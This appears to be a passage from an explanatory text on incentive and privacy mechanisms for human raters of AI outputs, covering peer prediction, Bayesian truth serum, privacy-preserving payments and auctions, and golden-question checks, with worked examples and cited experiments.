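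### Why agreement is not enough

The simplest scheme pays two raters when they give the same answer. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored points if their labels matched. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the other player will, is more likely to score by typing "lynx". The game therefore rewards people for giving the answer they expect from others, even if they know a better one.

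The same can happen with ratings. Suppose the collector pays raters for agreeing with each other, and every item pairs a cautious answer, A, with a blunter one, B. Two honest raters both prefer A on 80% of items, both prefer B on 5%, and split evenly on the other 15%. Each rater prefers B on 12.5% of items, and the other rater agrees on 40% of those, so a rater who prefers B earns more by reporting A.

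Honesty can pay more than lying when opinion is less one-sided. Suppose both raters prefer A on 50% of items, both prefer B on 20%, and they disagree on the other 30%, with each rater equally likely to be the one who prefers A. A rater who prefers A has a 77% chance that the other rater does too, and a rater who prefers B has a 57% chance. Honesty now pays more whichever output a rater prefers, as long as the other rater is honest. This is called a truthful equilibrium.

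At $1 for each agreement, two honest raters earn an average of 70 cents per item. If both always say A without reading anything, they earn $1 per item. This is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing their answer alone, but it is uninformative because the reports don't depend on what the raters think. It will appeal especially to raters who distrust the collector, since always giving the same cautious answer also looks safe to them.

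The collector can pay a rater $1 for matching another rater's answer to the same item and deduct $1 for matching that rater's answer to a different item. The deduction offsets the agreement that would occur anyway, so always saying A gives no advantage.

| What both raters do | Matches on the same item | Matches on different items | Average pay per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 70% | 54.5% | 15.5 cents |
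| Always say A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The 54.5% comes from each rater preferring A on 65% of items, since 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. The subtraction also fixes the lopsided case, where a rater who prefers B now, on average, gains 27.5 cents by saying so and loses 27.5 cents by saying A. Paying raters an additional flat fee of $1 per item would keep them from owing money without changing these incentives.

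The rewards are small compared with the payment and deduction at stake. In the earlier example, reading an item properly took effort worth 30 cents, so the collector would need to raise the payment and the deduction to about $2 each to make reading worthwhile.

### What the main methods assume

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction method in 2005. It turns each rater's report into a forecast of what another rater will say, and pays the rater according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example above, a report of A becomes a forecast of a 77% chance that the other rater will say A, and a report of B becomes a forecast of a 43% chance. If the pay is $1 minus the squared error, honest raters earn about 80 cents on average. Lying lowers a rater's expected pay because the rater is then paid on a forecast they don't believe.

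This method has two drawbacks. The collector and the raters must all know the probabilities in advance. The uninformative equilibrium also pays better, since two raters who always say A earn 95 cents each. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) explains that a collector who compares reports only with each other generally can't avoid such equilibria, but can make them less profitable.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works even if the collector doesn't know the probabilities. Each rater chooses an answer and predicts what share of raters will choose each option. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, describe the scoring. Raters earn points for accurate predictions, and their chosen answer scores

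ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. In the example, raters who prefer B expect 57% of others to agree, while raters who prefer A expect only 23% to choose B. Suppose 40 out of 100 choose B on a particular item. The average prediction for B is 33%, so B scores ln(0.40/0.33), or 0.19, while A scores −0.01. The less popular answer earns more on this item because more people chose it than expected.

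The truth serum needs many raters who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are likely to be distributed. It also makes the task longer, since raters have to predict other people's answers as well as give their own.

The subtraction in the table is a multi-task agreement score, which Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013. Raters give only their answers, and the collector needs no probabilities. But the items must be interchangeable to the raters, who must approach all of them in the same way. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, point out that comparisons aren't interchangeable, because the answers to different items are related. If people prefer output X to Y and Y to Z, they will probably prefer X to Z.

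### A payment for comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu use this relationship to set the payment. Suppose Ana compares output X with Y, Ben compares Z with Y, and Cal compares Z with X. Each answer counts as +1 if the rater prefers the first output named and −1 if they prefer the second. Ana's bonus-penalty payment is

payment = (Ana × Ben) − (Ana × Cal)

At $1 a point, Ana earns $2 if her answer matches Ben's but not Cal's, and loses $2 if it matches Cal's but not Ben's. Otherwise she gets nothing. Adding a flat $2 would keep her from ever owing money.

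If Ana prefers X to Y, other people probably think X is better too. A third output, Z, should then do better against Y than against X, so Ben is more likely to choose Z than Cal is. That makes Ana's answer more likely to match Ben's than Cal's. If she prefers Y, the same reasoning works in reverse.

Suppose the three outputs have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, but nobody knows which output has which score. If Ana prefers X, Ben has a 58.2% chance of choosing Z and Cal has a 41.8% chance of choosing Z. On average, an honest answer earns Ana 2 × (0.582 − 0.418), or about 33 cents, the opposite answer loses her the same amount, and clicking at random earns her nothing.

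The reasoning depends on strong stochastic transitivity. If most people prefer X to Y and most prefer Y to Z, the majority for X over Z must be larger than either of the other two. To see why, suppose X really is better than Y:

- If Z falls between them, it usually beats Y and loses to X.
- If Z is better than both, transitivity means that it beats Y by a larger majority than it beats X.
- If Z is worse than both, transitivity means that it loses to Y by a smaller majority than it loses to X.

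Z does better against Y every time. The payment can fail even when majorities rank the outputs consistently. In one of Chen, Feng and Yu's examples, 90% of people prefer each output to the next one down, but only 60% prefer the best to the worst. An honest answer would then lose Ana about 21 cents on average. This could happen with AI outputs if neighbouring answers differ by one obvious mistake, while the best and worst differ in so many ways that raters disagree about what matters. The Bradley-Terry model rules out this pattern, so developers who train reward models in the usual way already assume the transitivity that this payment needs.

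Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honest rating is an equilibrium, and that raters earn no more in any other equilibrium where everyone follows the same strategy. If everyone reports the opposite of what they think, they earn the same as honest raters, but raters who ignore the outputs earn nothing on average. The collector may need up to six times as many comparisons to give every pair the two related comparisons it requires.

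They tested the payment on existing data by calculating what people would have earned. The first dataset contains people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They focused on 249 women aged 30 to 49 with similar backgrounds, and averaged each woman's payment over 100 random draws of three kinds of sushi and two other people. With the real rankings, 76% would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Strong transitivity held for only 69% of the possible sets of three, so the payment can work despite some violations. Among all 5,000 people in the dataset, 78.5% would have earned a positive amount.

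The other dataset, which covers 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and their friendships, was used to test a related scheme that rewards a user for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a non-friend. When asked whether they listened to Lady Gaga, 76% of users would have earned a positive amount by answering truthfully, compared with 68.5% for the Beatles. The scheme worked less well for less popular artists. A collector that promises anonymity could hardly use it, because the scheme requires knowing who raters' friends are.

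Neither test shows that the payments make people more honest, because the people in the datasets had already given their answers for other reasons.

### Rankings, cut-offs and an unfinished proposal

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain agreement can work after all when raters rank several outputs. A rater gains a point for each pair of outputs that another rater puts in the same order and loses a point for each pair in the opposite order. Raters earn the most by ranking honestly if, before reading, they have no reason to expect any particular output to win. The earlier example with cautious and blunt answers fails this condition because raters know in advance that the cautious one is more popular.

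The collector can stop raters from coordinating on position by shuffling the outputs separately for each person, but raters can still coordinate on visible features such as length or caution. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* gives the example of people who should rank peer reviews by quality but rank them by the authors' institutions instead. This scheme also needs at least two people to order the same pair. The bonus-penalty payment works even if each pair has only one rater, so it better suits developers who collect one rating per pair.

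Ranking agreement has an advantage for raters who worry about losing work. Most peer prediction methods make honesty best on average, but a rater who needs a minimum score to keep their job cares more about the chance of falling below it. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) find that no earlier method naturally protects such a rater without strong assumptions, and they propose one that does for questions with two possible answers. The ranking scheme protects raters who rank longer lists, because an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any cut-off. When Chen, Feng and colleagues applied the scheme to real sushi rankings, honest rankings usually earned more than random ones, but at some cut-offs they didn't have better odds.

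*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) proposed a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement for the comparisons used to train language models. Its model of the rater includes both effort and truthfulness, and is meant to match the assumptions behind reward models. Manyika and colleagues hoped to prove that the framework has three properties, but had not yet done so when they proposed it: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. The names suggest that raters shouldn't be able to settle on uninformative answers, that honesty should be an equilibrium, and that effort should be rewarded.

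### Experiments with people

Gao and colleagues tested whether people choose the truthful equilibrium when a payment scheme has several equilibria. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk play a game about Halloween. Players knew that a house was equally likely to give out M&M's 20% or 70% of the time, and that it gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received one sweet and reported which kind it was. Their bonus depended on how their report compared with those of two or three other players. The game lasted 20 or 30 rounds, and after each round players saw a summary of the others' reports.

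Players played just over 100 games under each of four payment rules. Two rules paid players for matching one other player's report. One of these paid more for matching on M&M's, and the other paid the same for either sweet. The remaining two rules compared each report with three others, to make it unstable or unprofitable for everyone to give the same report.

| Payment rule | Bonus if all are honest | Bonus if all report the same sweet | Games ending with everyone on one sweet | Games ending with everyone honest |
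|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one player, M&M's worth more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Match one player, both worth the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Three others, agreement by all unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | – | None |
| Three others, agreement by all pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first two rules, many players learned to ignore their sweets. The last two rules mostly prevented that, but they didn't make groups honest. Many players switched between answers in no clear pattern, perhaps because the rules confused them. In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents, and two-thirds were honest throughout.

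That result is a reason not to replace flat pay too readily, but it doesn't show that flat pay is enough for rating work. Looking at a sweet takes no effort, and players on flat pay had nothing to gain by lying. But a rater comparing two long answers can save time by not reading them. The peer prediction players also stayed in the same group for the whole game, which made it easier to learn to coordinate. Raters don't usually see one another's answers, though they can share strategies on forums.

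Frank and colleagues got more encouraging results with the truth serum. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would average 50% tails. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43%, and the 1,822 in the truth serum group reported 47%, so the serum closed more than half of the gap. In a second experiment, about 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for higher numbers. The truth serum again made the reports more honest, though they still leaned towards high numbers. A third experiment asked people to name their price for a short task. Fewer people in the truth serum groups asked for the maximum, but nobody could tell which prices were honest.

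The scoring formula may not have caused these improvements. Participants read that researchers at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling and that the top third of scorers would get a bonus, but they didn't learn how the algorithm worked. In the dice experiment, honesty didn't differ significantly between participants who saw a live score beside each option and those who saw none. Frank and colleagues accept that the threat of detection may explain part of the effect, but they ruled out higher pay as the cause because extra money alone made no difference.

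The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their conditions differed. Gao and colleagues showed people the payment rules and gave them time to exploit those rules. Frank and colleagues kept the formula secret and tested whether people who stood to gain by lying would lie less. A collector can't assume that the truth serum would do as well once raters understood it, or that the peer prediction rules would do as badly if raters encountered them only once.

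Gao and colleagues also describe a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum determined their reward. Nobody could check the admissions. Lehmann considers the evidence for all these methods sparse and generally weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are also very hard to explain to respondents.

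### When raters distrust the payer

A truthful equilibrium is only useful if raters believe that the collector will follow the formula, and they can't tell from their earnings whether it does. In the example with Ana, the payment averages 33 cents with a standard deviation of $1.25, so she would need to rate about 60 items before she could be reasonably confident that her honest answers were earning more than zero on average.

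The collector could publish the formula and, after each payment, release the other answers used in the calculation, with names removed. Raters or their union could then recalculate the payments. An independent organisation could also do the calculation. Publishing the formula is less risky if raters earn nothing by always giving the same answer, as with the subtraction or the bonus-penalty payment. But paying different amounts conflicts with the earlier arrangement for anonymous pay, which required every payment code to be worth the same.

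Keeping a scoring formula secret makes it harder to exploit. But if the collector tells distrustful raters that a secret algorithm can detect lies, they may conclude that it is judging their opinions. The claim would also be misleading, since the truth serum only measures whether an answer is more common than predicted.

Raters must also expect one another to be honest. In the earlier example, two raters earn 15.5 cents an item on average. Suppose one of them prefers B but fears that saying so will cost 40 cents. If everyone else is honest, saying B earns 22 cents and saying A loses 22 cents, so honesty pays 44 cents more, just enough to outweigh the feared cost. If only half of those who prefer B say so, the difference falls to 22 cents and the rater does better to say A.

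In this example, a fearful rater who prefers B will say so only if they expect at least 90% of the others who prefer B to do the same. Each person who says A instead reduces the reward for the rest, and they may all end up saying A. Doubling the payments lowers the required share to 45%, but it also doubles the swings in pay, which may worry people who depend on the income.

One reply is that raters can learn to be honest from experience. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, prove that certain learners who choose strategies based only on how much each strategy has earned so far converge on honesty under a multi-task score. Other learners may never become honest, even if they have no regret in the long run. Many of the Halloween players learned from experience to ignore their sweets, though their payment rules didn't subtract chance agreement.

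The collector could also compare raters with people they already expect to be accurate and honest. Lehmann describes a trial in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some were told they would earn the most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", a separate group of highly skilled forecasters. Those people were more accurate than people on flat pay, and about as accurate as people paid according to what happened. A collector could recruit a reference group that doesn't depend on it for work and so has less to fear. But forecasts have right answers, and a reference group might not share the raters' tastes. If the collector can verify even a few answers, it can avoid the problem by tying bonuses to those "golden questions", since honesty on them pays whatever other raters do.

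Raters with minority views have a more basic objection. The truth serum and the multi-task score can both reward a minority answer, but they assume that raters have similar beliefs about what others think. The bonus-penalty payment assumes that raters have similar tastes. Suppose that 10% of raters, including Ana, would rank outputs in exactly the opposite order to everyone else. If the collector compares her with random raters, she loses about 26 cents an item by answering honestly and would gain 26 cents by reporting what the majority prefers. In the sushi data, nearly a quarter of the women would have earned nothing or lost money by being honest, and most of them would have earned more by reversing all their answers.

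People who know their views are unusual may already fear being identified or losing work, and a payment like this gives them another reason to hide what they think. Chen, Feng and Yu recognise that their assumption may fail on polarised subjects such as politics. The payment still worked on average when they stopped selecting similar people from the sushi data, but tastes in sushi are probably less divided than political opinions.

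The collector could compare raters only with others from the same community, but it would then have to ask about traits that make them easier to identify. Another option is to use a large and diverse pool. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models rather than people, proves that such a pool can make honesty worthwhile even when its members disagree about what others are likely to say. But this doesn't guarantee that someone with opposite tastes will earn more by being honest.

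All these payments also depend on raters caring about their pay and not about what happens to their ratings. In the example, Ana earns about 65 cents less per item if she reports the opposite of what she thinks. A rater who expects the finished model to take their job might gladly give up that money to train it badly.

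## Setting payments when the answer is private

A payment that depends on a rater's answer can reveal that answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each report whether output A or output B is better, and each earns $1 if they agree. If Ben reports A and earns nothing, he knows that Ana reported B. Peer prediction, which bases pay on comparisons between raters, therefore undermines the privacy that a fearful rater needs. Releasing the other answers so that raters can check their pay reveals even more. Paying every rater a flat fee avoids this problem but doesn't reward honesty.

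### Payments based on noisy totals

Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Buying Private Data without Verification*, compare each rater with a blurred total instead of with one other person. With 1,000 raters, the scheme works like this:

1. Each rater reports A or B to the organisation running the scheme, which counts anyone who stays out as a B.
2. The organisation counts the reports of A and adds random noise to the total. At ε = 0.06, the noise averages about 17 raters in either direction.
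3. It turns each report into a forecast. In the earlier peer prediction example, a rater who prefers A expects 77% of the others to prefer A, and a rater who prefers B expects 43%.
4. It pays each rater according to how close their forecast came to the noisy share, on a scale where lying earns nothing or less on average.

Ben's payment now depends on Ana's answer only through the total, where the noise hides her vote. Ana's own payment must still depend on her answer to reward honesty, so Ghosh and colleagues assume that only she can see her payment. They point out that if others could see it, no scheme could both protect her privacy and reward honesty.

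That assumption is doubtful for paid raters. Suppose nearly everyone would accept 20 cents or less for each unit of ε. If the noisy share were 70%, raters who reported A would get about 1.1 cents and those who reported B would get 0.1 cents. Anyone who saw both the published share and Ana's payment would know her answer. Paying one sum for many items would make her individual answers harder to work out.

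Ghosh and colleagues prove that the scheme has an equilibrium in which everyone whose price for privacy is below a chosen threshold answers truthfully. The organisation must know the forecasts in step 3 and a rough upper limit on most people's prices. Once a rater's answer is known, knowing the rater's level of fear must not help predict other people's views. The share of people above the threshold, who may lie or stay out, must be less than half the gap between the two forecasts. Here the gap is 34 percentage points, so more than 83% of raters must be willing to answer honestly.

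If 95% are willing, the estimate is within about 11 points of the truth at least 95% of the time. Honest raters earn an average of 1.2 to 1.7 cents each, so the total is at most about $17. With 10,000 raters, the same accuracy needs a tenth of the ε per person, so each payment shrinks to a tenth and the total stays the same. If the compensation people need for lost privacy depends on how much the published result could change an observer's beliefs, the total falls towards zero as more people join. These payments cover the loss of privacy but not the effort of reading.

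Ghosh and colleagues assume that raters trust the organisation, which receives every answer before adding the noise. The scheme is therefore better run by an independent intermediary than by a collector whom raters distrust.

### Paying raters who mask their own answers

*The Value of Privacy* (Wang, Ying and Zhang, 2016) drops the assumption that raters trust the collector. Each rater masks their own answer before reporting it and chooses how strongly. The collector sees only the report, so it can't tell a lightly masked answer from a random one.

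In their model, one output really is better, and each rater independently recognises it with probability θ. The collector pays a rater only for matching the majority of the other raters' masked reports. If the collector already expects one answer to be more common, it pays more for a match on the rarer answer.

Suppose θ is 0.8, the two outputs are equally likely to be better, and privacy costs the rater 20 cents per unit of ε. The collector wants raters to mask with two coins, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. With many raters, the formula sets the payment for a match at $1.78. The table shows what one rater can expect if the others use the two coins.

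| What the rater does | Chance of a match | Average pay | Privacy cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 89¢ | 0¢ | 89¢ |
| Masks strongly (ε = 0.5) | 57% | 102¢ | 10¢ | 92¢ |
| Uses two coins (ε = 1.1) | 65% | 116¢ | 22¢ | **94¢** |
| Masks lightly (ε = 2) | 73% | 130¢ | 40¢ | 90¢ |

Using the two coins gives the best result, so it is an equilibrium. But the rater receives $1.16 for a loss of privacy worth $0.22. The collector has to overpay because a rater who secretly masks more, or doesn't answer honestly at all, still matches the majority much of the time.

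Wang and colleagues prove that no other payment rule can do much better, as long as raters never have to pay the collector. If k is the cost of a little more ε, here 20 cents per unit, the average payment must be at least

k × (e^ε + 1)/e^ε × [θ(e^ε + 1)/(2θ − 1) − 1]

The proof starts with a collector who already knows which output is better and pays raters for matching the truth. Even that collector can't pay less than this amount, which is $1.16 in the example. A real collector has to use the majority in place of the truth, but as the number of raters grows, the majority is right more often and the extra cost shrinks exponentially.

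They also calculate the cheapest way to learn which output is better. With the same θ and k, and at most a 1% chance of error, the cost is lowest at an ε of about 1.7. The collector then needs 48 ratings at $1.85 each, or about $89, and no payment rule could bring the total below about $87. Without masking, 21 ratings would be enough by the same measure. At these prices, a collector could afford the scheme only for a small number of sensitive pairs.

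The model leaves out the effort of reading. Using two coins earns only 5 cents more than clicking at random, so a rater who would need 30 cents to make reading worth the effort would rather click. To get that rater to read, the collector would have to pay about $3.06 for a match. Raters would then choose an ε of about 2 and earn an average of $2.22.

As with simpler payments for agreement, raters earn more if they all report A. They then earn $1.78 per item, nearly twice the net gain from honesty. The model also treats minority preferences as mistakes, so raters with those preferences have a reason to misreport them.

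### How much masking to buy

The budget is simpler if we assume that raters follow the masking device and need compensation only for their loss of privacy. Stronger masking lowers the price of each rating but raises the number needed by a factor of c(ε)². *Integrated Private Data Trading Systems for Data Marketplaces* (2023) uses a similar pricing rule, in which the cost of privacy rises in proportion to ε.

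Suppose raters again want 20 cents per unit of ε, and the collector wants the precision of 1,000 unmasked ratings. The last two columns add a wage of 30 cents per rating for the effort of reading.

| ε | Ratings needed | Privacy payments | Wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16,671 | $1,667 | $5,001 | $6,668 |
| ln 3 (1.1) | 4,000 | $879 | $1,200 | $2,079 |
| ln 9 (2.2) | 1,563 | $687 | $469 | $1,156 |
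| 2.9 | 1,246 | $723 | $374 | $1,097 |
| 4 | 1,076 | $861 | $323 | $1,184 |

Privacy payments are lowest near ε = 2.2, where the device reports the true choice 90% of the time. Once wages are included, the total cost is lowest near ε = 2.9, because the collector pays raters for reading even when the device flips their answers. Higher wages make even weaker masking the cheapest choice. A collector that only minimises cost will therefore offer raters less protection than many of them might want.

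Most of the cost of privacy comes from raters' distrust of the collector. If 1,000 raters trusted the collector to add noise to their total instead of masking each report, it could offer ε = 0.2 for 4 cents each. This would cost $40 and add a typical error of only 0.7 percentage points. If the collector had to use the payments in *The Value of Privacy* to make masked reports honest, the cost at ε = ln 9 would rise from $687 to about $4,280.

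The results depend heavily on the pricing rule. At a constant 20 cents per unit, an unmasked rating would be infinitely expensive, but the rater in the earlier example feared an expected loss of only 40 cents from giving one honestly. Compensating 1,000 such raters would cost $400, less than any of the masked options. Masking saves money only if it reduces the feared loss by a larger factor than it increases the number of ratings needed.

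### Who refuses the offer

Raters with less to fear are more likely to accept any fixed payment. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, and that B is the riskier view to hold. If 90% of those who prefer A accept the offer but only 50% of those who prefer B do, the collector gets 54 raters who prefer A and 20 who prefer B, and would estimate support for A at 73% instead of 60%. Correcting for the coin tosses doesn't remove this error, because the raters who declined the offer never tossed a coin.

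Stronger masking can reduce this bias. An offer of 22 cents at ε = 1.1 attracts people who want up to 20 cents per unit of ε, while the same offer at ε = 0.5 attracts people who want up to 44 cents. Stronger masking may therefore produce a more representative sample, even if it looks wasteful in the budget.

The collector could instead ask each rater to name a price. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) shows that an accurate estimate needs data from nearly everyone, so buying only from the cheapest few doesn't work. To get within 10 percentage points of the true figure, its auction buys from the 938 people with the lowest prices out of 1,000. It pays each of them the 939th-lowest price, so nobody gains by exaggerating. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (2022) shows how to calculate payments that leave people almost nothing to gain by misstating their price,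 even when they mask their own data.

But the price a person asks can itself reveal private information. Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who visits a cancer specialist and then asks much more for her medical data. Similarly, a rater who wants $5 to compare two answers about the government, but 20 cents to compare two recipes, reveals something about their view of the government.

### When no price is enough

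Ghosh and Roth consider auctions that must compensate everyone for their loss of privacy, including what their asking price reveals, with no upper limit on that price. They prove that no such auction with finite payments can reliably tell a population where everyone would answer yes from one where everyone would answer no.

Suppose everyone asks for at least $1 million per unit of ε. Any useful estimate uses at least 0.29 units of ε in total, so the collector must pay at least $288,000. But the total payment mustn't reveal that people asked for so much, so the collector would have to pay at least $288,000 even if everyone would have settled for 20 cents. Since people could ask for any amount, no finite payment is large enough.

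Hiding the payments doesn't solve the problem. Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, prove a stronger result that holds even if outsiders see only the final estimate. Their argument has three steps:

1. People who don't care about privacy could pretend to care enormously. To discourage this, the collector can't pay them more for pretending.
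2. Someone who really does care enormously therefore gets no more than an indifferent person would. That is enough compensation only if their answer has almost no effect on the estimate.
3. The same applies to each person in turn. Changing everyone's answer from no to yes, one person at a time, therefore changes the estimate too little to reveal the difference.

Each way around these results has a drawback. The collector could cap the price, but people who want more would stay out, which brings back the original bias. If everyone's possible loss has a known limit, the collector can pay them all that amount, though this may be expensive. Fleischer and Lyu's *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) assumes the collector knows how privacy costs are distributed among people with each answer. Its guarantees depend on those distributions being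 right, and a collector could hardly learn them from raters who distrust it.

Nissim and colleagues instead assume that everyone knows which answer is more sensitive. Anyone who asks for too much gets no money, and the collector counts them as having given the less sensitive answer. With a budget of $200 for 1,000 people and ε = 0.1, each person gets 20 cents if their price is at most $1 per unit of ε. If 5% of people hold the sensitive view and have a higher price, the estimate for that view will be about 5 percentage points too low. The direction of this error is predictable, but in rating work people may disagree about which answer is more sensitive, especially when the subject is politics.

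*Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012) describes a method in which the collector raises its offer until almost everyone accepts. The collector makes one offer to each person in a random batch. If too many refuse, it makes a higher offer to a new batch. It bases its estimate only on the final batch. People can't gain by holding out, because they never get a second offer. For an estimate within 10 points, the published version starts with a batch of 10,000 people and stops when about 98.75% accept, though Ligett and Roth didn't try to minimise those numbers.

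The method doesn't compensate people who refuse, even though refusing can reveal which answer they prefer. If only people who prefer B would turn down an offer, then anyone who turns it down reveals that they prefer B. The collector publishes only a noisy count of acceptances, but it still sees each refusal. A platform worker who fears a record of refusals may accept the offer and then lie.

Most of this theory assumes that people can withhold their data but can't falsify it, as with a blood test or a hospital record. But raters can give false ratings, so full participation doesn't guarantee honest answers.

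### Does higher pay reassure raters?

The auctions and rising offers also assume that the size of an offer doesn't change how risky people think it is to accept. Suppose a rater sees a 2% chance of losing $20 and would want 40 cents to cover it. If the collector offers 60 cents, the rater may wonder why the offer is so high and raise the estimate to 4%. The rater would then want 80 cents and refuse.

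Cryder, London and colleagues (2010), in *Informative inducement*, tested this effect in three online experiments in 2007 and 2008. They varied the payment for potentially risky research studies, then measured how interested people were and how risky they thought the studies would be. Cryder told St. Louis Public Radio that people thought higher-paying studies were riskier and considered the information about them more carefully. Higher pay still attracted more people, despite the greater perceived risk.

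Other evidence is mixed. *Pill or bill* contrasts these experiments with a 2004 study by Bentley and Thacker that found no relationship between payment and perceived risk, possibly because the two studies measured risk differently. In interviews for *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials*, healthy volunteers commonly used pay to judge how risky a drug trial was. They had some reason to, since according to *When money talks*, about a third of research institutes in a survey said they consider expected risk when setting pay.

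Money may also fail to persuade the most worried people. In *Attitudes Toward Payment for Research Participation*, a survey of people living with HIV in the United States, 46% of respondents could imagine a study so risky that no payment would convince them to join. They were thinking of medical harm, so the figure may not apply to raters who fear losing work or privacy.

None of these studies tested pay for rating AI outputs or whether higher pay makes answers more honest. Among the Gulf War veterans in the earlier postal trial, doubling the payment increased replies but didn't significantly increase disclosure. A collector could test both effects by randomly varying the pay in a pilot, then asking raters how likely they think it is that an honest answer would harm them.

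For now, paying extra only for sensitive items looks unwise, because it marks those items as dangerous. A higher flat rate for a mixed batch avoids singling them out. In Relias Media's *High pay*, Cryder advises research organisations to tell participants whether the payment reflects risk, since people otherwise assume it does. Raters who distrust the collector may not believe its explanation, so an intermediary or a union might have to give it.

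## Checking that ratings are considered

Paid raters can click without reading, so collectors check their work. The most reliable checks use items with an obvious answer, which raters have the least reason to lie about. Other checks record so much about raters that they can make them more distrustful and their ratings worse.

### Golden questions

A collector can catch careless clicking by mixing in golden questions, which are items with known or near-certain answers. Liu and colleagues give two rules for choosing them. The answer must be clear, because on an item that splits people evenly, a thoughtful rater looks the same as one who clicks at random. Golden questions must also resemble the other items, or raters will recognize them and read only those.

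They find suitable items with a reward model:

1. The reward model estimates P, the chance that a rater prefers A, for each pair of answers.
2. The collector calculates certainty as 2 × |P − ½|. This is 0 when P is 50% and 0.9 when P is 95%.
3. The collector takes the most certain items as candidates.
4. People read the candidates and discard any with a doubtful answer.

The last step matters because reward models make mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested one on six preference datasets, using the 10% of items where its confidence was highest. In most datasets it matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. If 5% of golden questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, a perfectly careful rater who answered 25 of them would have a 72% chance of losing at least one mark.

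Fear can also make the answer key wrong. If earlier raters gave safe answers out of fear, a reward model trained on their ratings may be nearly certain that the safe answer is better, and honest raters who disagree would fail the check. The people who confirm golden questions should therefore hold varied views and not depend on the collector for work.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were golden questions. They earned £1, plus £0.50 if they got both golden questions right, and knew that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other items. Half saw the golden questions unaltered, and the other half saw them with an added instruction to click a particular answer, a common device in surveys. The table shows accuracy on the remaining seven items.

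| Type of check | Raters who passed | Raters who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructions to click | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated careful raters from careless ones somewhat better, but the two gaps differ by only four points in a small sample. Everyone had the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made people more careful. The other seven items also had fairly clear answers, so accuracy on them doesn't indicate how honestly raters would answer contested ones.

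Instructions to click a particular answer can also mean paying raters to give false ratings, which a collector that wants honest ratings shouldn't do. One required raters to choose an answer full of tips for making an ex feel bad on social media, although the task was to pick the safer answer.

### Why extra golden questions help so slowly

Two golden questions are too few, since someone clicking at random passes both a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest a few tens, or up to a hundred. Adding more helps less than expected because raters adjust to the test.

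Suppose each golden question measures a rater's care with a random error of one unit, and the rater gets a bonus if their average over n questions is above a pass mark. The average has a typical error of 1/√n. If the rater's care stayed a fixed distance above the pass mark, their chance of failing would shrink exponentially as n grew. But a rater who is almost certain to pass can save effort by reading less carefully. They will keep cutting back until the effort saved is no longer worth the added risk of losing the bonus. Their margin above the pass mark, m, then satisfies

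W × √(n/2π) × e^(−nm²/2) = k

where W is the bonus and k is the cost of one more unit of care. The left side is the amount that a little extra care adds to the expected bonus, per unit of care. For large n, the solution is a margin of about √(log n) typical errors, and the chance of scoring that far below one's true level is roughly 1/√(n log n).

The table assumes W equals k. The last column shows what would happen if the rater stayed as careful as they were with 25 questions.

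| Golden questions | Margin the rater chooses | Chance of failing | Chance of failing with the original margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 2.1% | 1 in 770,000 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the collector's loss from being unable to observe raters' care directly shrinks at a rate of 1/√(n log n), and that no pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee a faster rate. The collector should set the pass mark close to the level of care it wants, because raters will take only slightly more care than the mark requires.

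Paying in proportion to the score works better, with a loss that shrinks at a rate of 1/n. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by largely the same group, proves that no other payment rule improves on that rate. Liu and colleagues note that proportional pay gives the collector less control over exactly how careful raters are. But it is easier on raters who distrust the collector. If a £0.50 bonus is spread over 25 golden questions, a disputed answer costs a rater 2p instead of the whole bonus.

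### Asking the same question twice

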